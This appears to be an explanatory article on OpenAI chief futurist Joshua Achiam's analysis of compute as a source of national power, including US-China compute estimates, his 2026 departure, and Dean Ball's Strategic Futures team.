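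By 2026 people were paying for a great deal of extra AI reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in its May newsletter *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's researchers were roughly doubling their use of coding agents every month, measured by what it would have cost a customer. This suggests that they found the agents useful, though they were not paying for them themselves.

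Models that can think for longer are also harder to assess. Pruet and colleagues pointed out that a model may fail a task when given little computing power but succeed when given enough. A government that tested a rival's model with too little could easily conclude that it was harmless.

Achiam's main example was strategic advice to governments, which is hard to check. A president who asks for a hundred plans to end a blockade can try only one, and may not know for years whether it was the best, whereas a code-breaker can test a thousand ideas against a real message. The experiments on software and mathematics support his claim much better for code-breaking than for strategic advice.

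### The chess analogy

Achiam explained the advantage by comparing two chess programs. A chess program examines possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those, then uses the outcomes of these lines of play to choose its first move. He said a program that can look ten moves ahead will probably always beat one that can look only five. Similarly, a country with much more computing power for thinking ahead would probably come up with a better strategy and carry it out more successfully.

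He did not discuss how much more computing the extra five moves require. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, but a good program can skip most of them. If each extra move of depth multiplies the positions the program must examine by six, looking five moves further takes 6⁵, or 7,776, times as much computing.

| Lead in computing power | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.4 |
| 10 times | 1.3 |
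| 100 times | 2.6 |
| 7,776 times | 5 |

A tenfold lead in computing power, which would be enormous between two great powers, lets a program look little more than one step further ahead. A better program might add more. If it could narrow each choice to two moves worth examining, looking five more steps ahead would take only 32 times as much computing, and a tenfold lead would add about three steps. A country with clever programmers and fewer chips could then look further ahead than its richer rival.

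Chess also makes the idea look stronger than it is, because its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. A government has to guess how its rival will respond. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting a whole sequence right is 59% for five responses and 35% for ten. Examining more sequences does not make the guesses more accurate, though more computing power might help in other ways.

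### Planning depth and traps

Pruet and colleagues defined a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably judge the consequences, given realistic limits on time, computing power and noise. They argued that even one extra step might matter because many operations contain traps, in which a move seems attractive until the planner looks more than a certain number of steps ahead. They called logistics a classic example.

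Suppose an army moves its fuel depots to a cheaper port and gradually closes the old ones. Its rival waits until the army depends on the new port, then blockades it. If the blockade is seven steps away, a planner that looks six steps ahead sees only the savings. With ten times the computing power, the same planner could look just over seven steps ahead and would reject the move. Pruet and colleagues therefore expected sudden jumps in what a country could do to its rivals, even if its computing power grew smoothly.

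But the extra step helps only with traps at about that depth. Both sides would see a blockade four steps away, and neither would see one twelve steps away. Pruet and colleagues did not estimate how many real traps lie in the range where a tenfold lead would matter. The army could also protect itself without seeing the trap, by keeping some of its old depots open.

More worryingly, Pruet and colleagues warned that traps could spread even if nobody intended to escalate. If a trap gains its maker 10 when it works and loses 1 when the rival declines it, it is worth setting whenever the chance of success is above one in eleven. A country could therefore start setting traps with very little confidence that its rival was short-sighted, and AI could make them easy to design.

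### Two countries and the temptation to attack

A large lead can be dangerous for the country that has it. Achiam told the forum that nations have an incentive to seek "compute parity or compute overmatch", but that a country pulling far ahead could threaten the others. Pruet and colleagues examined this danger with a simple scenario in which one country leads in AI and can either race ahead or accept an agreement that preserves rough parity. The other country is permanently behind and can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI.

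The paper gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented to illustrate the argument. They show how much the weaker country loses.

| Weaker country's choice | Benefits of AI grow gradually | Benefits of AI arrive abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 100 |
| Attack | 50 | 50 |

If the benefits grow gradually, the weaker country ends up somewhat poorer and weaker than its rival, which is much better than a war. If they arrive abruptly, waiting may leave it defenseless, and attacking its rival becomes the smaller loss. Laird compared that situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

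In practice the weaker country would not know which column it was in. If it thinks the chance of an abrupt change is *p*, its expected loss from waiting is

*10 + 90p*

This exceeds 50 when *p* is above 44%. A government that put the chance at 30% would wait, and one that put it at 60% would attack, even if the benefits later turned out to be gradual. Pruet and colleagues therefore considered it stabilizing for a country to believe it had time to respond.

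The answer also changes if the attack might fail. If it has a 50% chance of working, and failure leaves the weaker country to suffer the abrupt loss as well, the expected total loss is 50 plus half of 100, or 100, which is no better than waiting. A leading country that spread its data centers widely enough could make an attack pointless, though it might then feel freer to race.

Pruet and colleagues mentioned an economic model from Epoch AI in which AI doubles world productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times as large as any before. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power used to train the most notable models had grown about 4.1 times a year since 2010. At that pace, 2,500-fold growth would take about five and a half years. Nobody knows whether 2,500 is the right number, so countries may not get that much warning. A third possibility,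 which Pruet and colleagues call "spiky AI", is that models become exceptionally good in a few areas, such as cyberattacks, but remain ordinary in others. A country could then be nearly level with its rival overall and still have reason for alarm about one field.

The scenario leaves out the United States' existing efforts to hold the weaker side back. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American export controls as an attempt to choke off China's supply of computing power while industrial policy widens the gap. A country under such controls has more reason to believe it will stay behind, so the controls protect the leader's advantage but also raise the weaker side's expected loss from waiting.

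### The gap between the United States and China

These estimates all put the United States ahead of China, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave the United States about 75% of the performance in its data and China 15%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) put the American advantage in AI computing power at nine to one. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States had roughly seven times China's capacity. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, showed a much smaller lead. In it, Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put the American share of the world's computing capacity at 46% and China's at 21%.

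| Source | Date | American lead | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | 5 times | AI supercomputers in one data set |
| Wu, quoted by Li | September 2026 | 2.2 times | Computing capacity of all kinds |
| Parrack | October 2026 | 9 times | AI computing power |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | About 7 times | Computing capacity |

Wu's figure is probably lower because it includes ordinary servers, which are not very useful for running large models. The other figures are closer to what Achiam meant.

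Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, nearly double its capacity in May. Epoch AI also found that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of a single chip family, the TPU, in the third quarter of 2026, about 25 times the data center's November capacity.

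China will find it hard to catch up using its own chips. Advanced AI chips need a fast and scarce kind of memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its lead in computing power per unit of memory to rise from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a lead in total computing power of about 200 times in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028.

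If computing power mattered as much as Achiam's analogy suggests, a sevenfold lead should produce clearly better models, but Wang put American laboratories only six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. In cyber capabilities, one of the areas where the paper raised concerns about spiky AI, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Logarithmic returns to computing power would produce roughly this gap, although Chinese laboratories may also be learning from their rivals' methods. A six-month lead could still be decisive if progress were abrupt enough.

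Parrack makes a better case for the importance of the gap than the chess analogy does. He argues that America's real edge is the amount of AI it can run, more than its models' lead of a few months. With nine times the computing power, a country can run far more AI researchers at once, or far more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. Unlike search depth, this advantage does not grow only with the logarithm of computing power. A country with nine times as many systems checking software for flaws can check roughly nine times as much software, even if none of them is more capable than its rival's. The benefits would mostly arrive gradually, which puts them in the safer column of the table.

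### National Inference Compute and Compute Mobilization Latency

Counting chips gives only a rough idea of how much AI work a country can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. Pruet and colleagues proposed two measures that would better tell governments what they need to know.

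National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce tokens, or some other useful output, at a given quality. The definition must include quality because a small model can produce huge numbers of tokens that would be useless for planning a campaign. This requirement also makes the measure hard to use, since someone has to keep deciding which models are good enough to count.

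Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. Suppose country A can supply 10 units of computing power a day but needs 60 days to take control of them, while country B can supply 2 units a day after 5 days. In a month-long crisis, B gets 50 units and A gets none. A overtakes B in total units only after about 74 days.

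Laird observed in February that no established equivalents of either measure existed, and nobody appears to have adopted either one since. Ten weeks before the paper, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* that America should maximize a similar measure, its "gross domestic intelligence". Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that analysts at Morgan Stanley expected investors to start comparing countries by a measure of that name, which they based on access to chips, network equipment and data centers.

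China had a national target of 300 exaflops of raw computing speed in 2025, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). It has also begun to count in tokens. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) cites a forecast by China Telecom's research institute that the country would use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026, or about 3.2 billion a second. Li also reported that a new domestic supercluster could meet 5% to 10% of the country's demand for tokens if it did nothing else. These figures resemble National Inference Compute, but they don't specify a level of quality, and the forecast is for tokens used rather than the capacity to produce them.

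China may have an advantage in how quickly it can mobilize computing power, which chip counts don't measure. Its current five-year plan includes a network to connect computing facilities across the country, and Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its computing power when the United States could not. Pooling might be difficult in the United States because the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A president who had secured the cooperation of OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to approach many other owners, who might reasonably object because they have customers to serve.

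### OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI earns money when people use more tokens, and it needs data centers to produce them, so it benefits from the argument that governments should worry about having too little computing power. It had made a related argument before Achiam became chief futurist. In an infrastructure blueprint, OpenAI (2025) warned of an "Electron Gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total American capacity.

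According to OpenAI's written summary of the February talk, competition between nations reinforced the importance of "investing in compute capacity as a foundation of national power and global stability". In the recorded talk, Achiam said that nations had an incentive to build up computing power, that a large lead could frighten others, and that the subject needed rigorous study. He did not tell governments to invest, but in the summary OpenAI turned the dangerous incentive he had described into a reason to do so.

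People who don't sell computing power have also argued that it matters. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted nine months before the paper that Chinese models would soon match American ones, and that total computing capacity would remain America's real advantage. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the RAND researcher Lennart Heim and the historian Chris Miller discussed what models' longer thinking meant for export controls. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) said that democracies had a "narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure. Anthropic agreed in *2028* (2026), calling access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI, but it has much the same interest as OpenAI.

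OpenAI therefore did not invent the idea to sell tokens, but the objection is stronger against the remedy. Two countries cannot both have overmatch, and if each multiplies its computing power by ten, the ratio between them stays the same. By the chess arithmetic, both would see about one step further and neither would gain on the other, while their suppliers would have sold ten times as much. Pruet and colleagues acknowledged that a nation could weaken itself by putting too much money into the wrong path for AI. OpenAI could help governments avoid that mistake by publishing tests of how much its models' strategic advice improves with more thinking, but the paper contains none.

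### Achiam's call for off-ramps

Achiam ended his answer on computing power by asking for ways to de-escalate, or "off ramps", wherever an advantage in computing power created a risk of escalation. In what he admitted was a "spicy analogy", he compared the task to the work of strategists in the 1950s and 1960s, who had to learn both how to win a conflict with nuclear missiles and how to stop one from growing.

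He did not describe any, but the two-nation case suggests where to look. If the leader agreed to share enough of AI's benefits to reduce the weaker country's loss from an abrupt change from 100 to 40, an attack that meant a loss of 50 would no longer make sense. But the leader wants to keep its lead even when nobody threatens it because, as Pruet and colleagues noted, AI is useful in peacetime. Sharing would mean giving up something valuable to reduce a danger that the leader's own voters might not believe in.

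Parrack's argument could make that concession easier. If America's main advantage is its amount of computing power, the country can slow development of its most advanced models without losing its overall position. He treats this as a question of American strategy and considers the danger that export controls fail or that China pulls ahead by accident. If the leading country slowed down, a frightened rival would also have more time before it had to decide whether to attack.

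Satellites could also help. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from pictures of its cooling equipment, and found that its buildings took about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to full operation. A rival with satellite images would therefore have a good idea of how much new capacity was coming, and when. But the images would not show an algorithm that made existing chips twice as useful, or a government order diverting those chips from customers to the army.

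## Achiam's departure and the Strategic Futures team

Achiam announced on 7 July 2026, after 146 days as chief futurist, that he was leaving OpenAI. He gave no specific reason. According to 秦, who quoted his announcement at length in Chinese, Achiam wrote that he had been considering the idea for a long time and that the moment now felt right. He said the world had glimpsed the secret, apparently meaning how powerful AI could become, so he could also work for the mission outside a leading laboratory. His last day would be 24 July.

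Most of the message was cheerful. He wrote that computers couldn't talk or think when he arrived as an intern. Nine years later they were solving problems at the frontier of science, and he had a two-year-old son. He expected that meeting everyone's basic needs would one day stop being a problem, and that people might be embarrassed to have set the bar so low. But he also wrote that humanity's future depended on every choice people made about AGI and superintelligence, and that everything hung by a thread. That sounds much more like the chaos model, which he had once weighted at 10%, than the gradual model he preferred, though it may just be how people write farewells.

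### Why he left

The message contained no reported complaint about OpenAI, so the simplest explanation is that Achiam wanted to do something else. He was 34 and had worked there since he was 25. Judging by what he told the court about his shares, he did not urgently need a salary. The trial had ended seven weeks earlier, which may be part of why he left when he did.

Many other senior people left OpenAI in 2026. The table lists the departures that Fortune (2026) and Axios reported in the same week of August, when Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, announced his exit.

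| Month | Business, products and science | Safety, ethics and mission |
|---|---|---|
| April | Bill Peebles, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan | |
| June | Barret Zoph | |
| July | Fidji Simo | Joshua Achiam, Johannes Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal |
| August | Brad Lightcap, Denise Dresser | Chloé Bakalar |

Seven of the eleven worked on the commercial, product or science side. Zoph, who had left in 2024, returned in early 2026 to run enterprise sales and stayed about five months, roughly as long as Achiam was chief futurist. Axios attributed the turnover mainly to strategy, saying Greg Brockman wanted a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in selling to businesses.

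The timing of the departures is less reassuring. Nobody on the list who left before July worked on safety, ethics or the mission, but four of the seven who left in July and August did. If a tenth of OpenAI's senior staff had such jobs, about one such departure in eleven would be normal, and four would look like a pattern. But the actual share isn't public, and reporters may be quicker to notice when a safety researcher leaves.

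Several accounts treated Achiam as one more safety-minded person leaving as OpenAI prepared to go public. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of Wired's report, listed his exit among departures that began in 2024, including those of Jan Leike, Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and Andrea Vallone. 吕 called his exit typical and cited unnamed people in the industry who thought commercial competition was eroding OpenAI's original character. 吕 also counted Mira Murati among the technical safety experts OpenAI had lost, although she had been chief technical officer of the whole company.

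OpenAI said in early June that it had filed confidentially for the planned listing, and 秦 reported a current valuation of $852 billion and hopes of reaching $1 trillion. But nobody has shown how the listing affected Achiam's decision. Unlike Leike, Achiam did not accuse OpenAI of neglecting safety when he resigned, though he had been willing to criticize the company over the subpoenas. His silence is only weak evidence that he wasn't leaving in protest, because he may still have owned shares, and in May he had told a jury that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety.

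Achiam could write, give talks and consult experts from anywhere, but only an insider could see unreleased models and join discussions about them before decisions were final. By July he evidently no longer thought this access was worth staying for. He may have found that colleagues rarely took his advice, or he may simply have believed, as he wrote, that the work no longer had to happen inside a laboratory.

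### Dean Ball and his team

Nineteen days before Achiam's announcement, Dean Ball gave nearly the opposite reason for joining OpenAI. Ball had been a senior AI adviser in the White House and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argued that the leading labs would shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about how to govern AI. He thought his ideas on governance would stay "hopelessly abstract" unless he worked inside a lab. He had been considering such a move for a few months when OpenAI offered him the job.

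Achiam and Ball did not necessarily disagree. Achiam already had nine years' experience of how a lab worked. Ball, who had none, said that he needed to work inside one because of his particular career, and that this was not a rule for everyone in AI policy.

Ball started on 6 July, the day before Achiam announced that he was leaving. Ball's Strategic Futures team was to be small and to work on public policy, such as proposals for legislation, and on OpenAI's internal governance, the rules the company sets for itself. He planned to recruit from many disciplines and did not require applicants to know machine learning or AI policy.

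| | Chief futurist | Strategic Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | AI's social, economic, scientific and security effects | Catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, jobs, and relations between laboratories, governments and society |
| Reporting line | Not disclosed | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer |
| Staff | Achiam, working with Pruet | A "small" team, size not disclosed |
| Internal governance | Achiam joined discussions and gave advice | An explicit part of the team's work |
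| Freedom to publish | No published terms | OpenAI does not approve or edit Ball's newsletter, book or posts on X |

Ball's and Achiam's subjects overlap on jobs and large dangers, but Ball's are closer to decisions that somebody has to make soon. A legislator can vote on a bill about self-improving AI, whereas Achiam's question about how computing power changes rivalry between nations may take years to answer.

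Ball also had a clearer route into the company's decisions, though Achiam may have had one just as good. If Ball's team concluded that OpenAI should let an AI system help train its successor only after a person had reviewed the plan, he could take the proposal to Kwon, who could reject it or put it to the other executives. Ball wrote of working "in close collaboration" with technical staff, lawyers, the Preparedness team and executives, but did not claim any power to approve or delay anything.

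### Ball's independence

Ball said that his key condition for taking the job was the freedom to disagree with OpenAI in public. Kwon seemed content with this, telling Axios that he and Ball would not always agree, "which is a good thing". Ball also remained a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, the think tank's leaders, Graves and Bodach (2026), called the arrangement closer to an expansion of their relationship with him than an exit.

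Achiam had no comparable public assurance in October 2025, when he wrote that criticizing the subpoenas might put his career at risk. But Ball's assurance might not have covered that criticism. Ball made exceptions for future products, confidential plans and prominent litigation involving OpenAI. The subpoenas came out of Musk's lawsuit, so OpenAI's lawyers might have told Ball not to discuss them. Ball would also have been criticizing his own manager, Kwon, who defended the subpoenas.

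The exception for products could matter even more. If Ball learned that OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model, he could object internally but might have to stay silent in public until after the launch. His arrangement protects his freedom to give opinions on AI policy much better than his freedom to warn the public about what he learns at work, and learning from the inside was his main reason for joining.

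### What Strategic Futures published

Forty-five days after starting, Ball had the kind of blog Achiam had planned. OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*, the blog's index page, listed posts from 20 August, 1 October and 28 October, and Ball added another on 18 November. The posts appeared every 30 days on average, about half as often as Achiam had hoped.

Not all of this was clearly the team's work. In *The future of the firm*, posted on 28 October, Asirvatham and Mokski described the blog as a platform for "independent voices" and their essay as the second in a series on the next economy. The two work at OpenAI but did not present themselves as members of Strategic Futures. They asked how companies would change as AI took jobs below, beside and between people, including whether workers would gain or lose control and whether pay gaps would grow. These questions would have fitted easily into Achiam's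 economic area.

Ball (2026) wrote about power in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, arguing that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people. Governments relied on soldiers, police and officials to enforce their decisions, and on workers' taxes for revenue. If autonomous weapons and software can enforce those decisions, and data centers can supply the revenue, a government may no longer have to bargain with its population.

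Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work, and a general strike halves those taxes. The government loses 40% of its revenue and will probably negotiate. If it gets only 10% from taxes on work and the rest from automated companies, the same strike costs it 5%. People might still vote in both cases, but in the second they would have much less leverage over a government that ignored the result. Ball considered this kind of risk the largest and most serious in the long run.

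Achiam wanted strong actors to check one another, as the framers of the American constitution did. He did not want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious person could harm millions would also be badly balanced. One of his principles was that people should be able to trace a high-stakes action by an AI system to a responsible person or organization. Another was that people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. He admitted that his principles were in tension, and these two are hard to combine. If an anonymous user's agent empties someone's bank account, investigators can trace the theft to the user only if someone recorded the user's identity. A hacker or an overreaching government could then try to obtain that record.

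Ball also wrote that no single company or small group of companies should control the economy. Adopting that principle would limit OpenAI, but a notice above the essay said that the views were Ball's and not necessarily the company's. This allowed Ball to write independently, and it meant that the essay did not commit OpenAI to anything.

On 22 October Ball developed the theme in a lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported his claim that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines increasingly control companies and governments. He said people shared "the intuition that it is inevitable", though they did not agree that it was good. In the published version, *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) warned that governments were likely to make much of their AI policy while dealing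 with one urgent problem after another. He thought they also needed a sense of where things were heading.

Achiam had wanted to provide much the same thing, but he and Ball seem to disagree about how much can be changed. In 2023, Achiam argued against relying on keeping AI away from power, a position close to the intuition Ball was asking his audience to resist.

### Whether Ball replaced Achiam

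徐 presented Achiam's departure and Ball's arrival as parts of the same change, in which OpenAI pushed aside safety idealists and brought in people who understood Washington. 徐 attributed this view to unnamed industry observers.

The order of events suggests that OpenAI did not hire Ball simply to replace Achiam. It had hired Ball by 18 June, when Achiam was still chief futurist and had not announced his departure, and it gave Ball a new team and a different title. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) pointed to other reasons for the hire, including the planned listing and an investigation of the company by 42 state attorneys general. A week earlier, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models over export rules. After seeing that happen to a competitor, OpenAI would have wanted someone with Ball's experience whether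 or not Achiam stayed.

Still, the dates do not rule out a planned handover. Achiam had been thinking about leaving for a long time and may have told OpenAI's leaders before he told the public. Some of his work also resembled Ball's, since 秦 reported that Achiam had worked with Chris Lehane on government regulation of AI that would support OpenAI's mission. Ball did not mention the chief futurist when he listed the groups he expected to work with, even though their subjects overlapped. Perhaps he knew the post would soon be vacant, or an office of two people was too small to list.

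Strategic Futures has more in common with the old Mission Alignment team than with the chief futurist's office. Data Phoenix described part of that team's job as making sure OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with its mission. Ball's team was likewise a small group working across the company on OpenAI's conduct and its relations with the outside world. In July, OpenAI may therefore have partly filled the gap it left in February. The match is imperfect, because Ball did not describe his job in terms of OpenAI's mission, and much of his experience was in government, while Achiam came from technical safety research.

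The title of chief futurist seems to have lapsed. 秦 and 吕 both reported in July that OpenAI had not announced a successor, and no later appointment is known.

### Achiam and Pruet after July

Achiam did not name a new employer in the reported parts of his farewell message, but said he would keep working towards a peaceful and prosperous future wherever he went next. Axios did not mention a new job for him either when it covered the summer's departures in August.

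Pruet's position after Achiam left is unclear. Neither 秦 nor 吕 mentioned him when reporting the resignation, and Ball did not name him in the posts introducing Strategic Futures. If Pruet stayed at OpenAI, he could have continued his research on international security with Sasha Baker's national security policy staff, since Baker had promoted the paper he wrote with Achiam. Ball had said his team would work with national security policy staff, among others.
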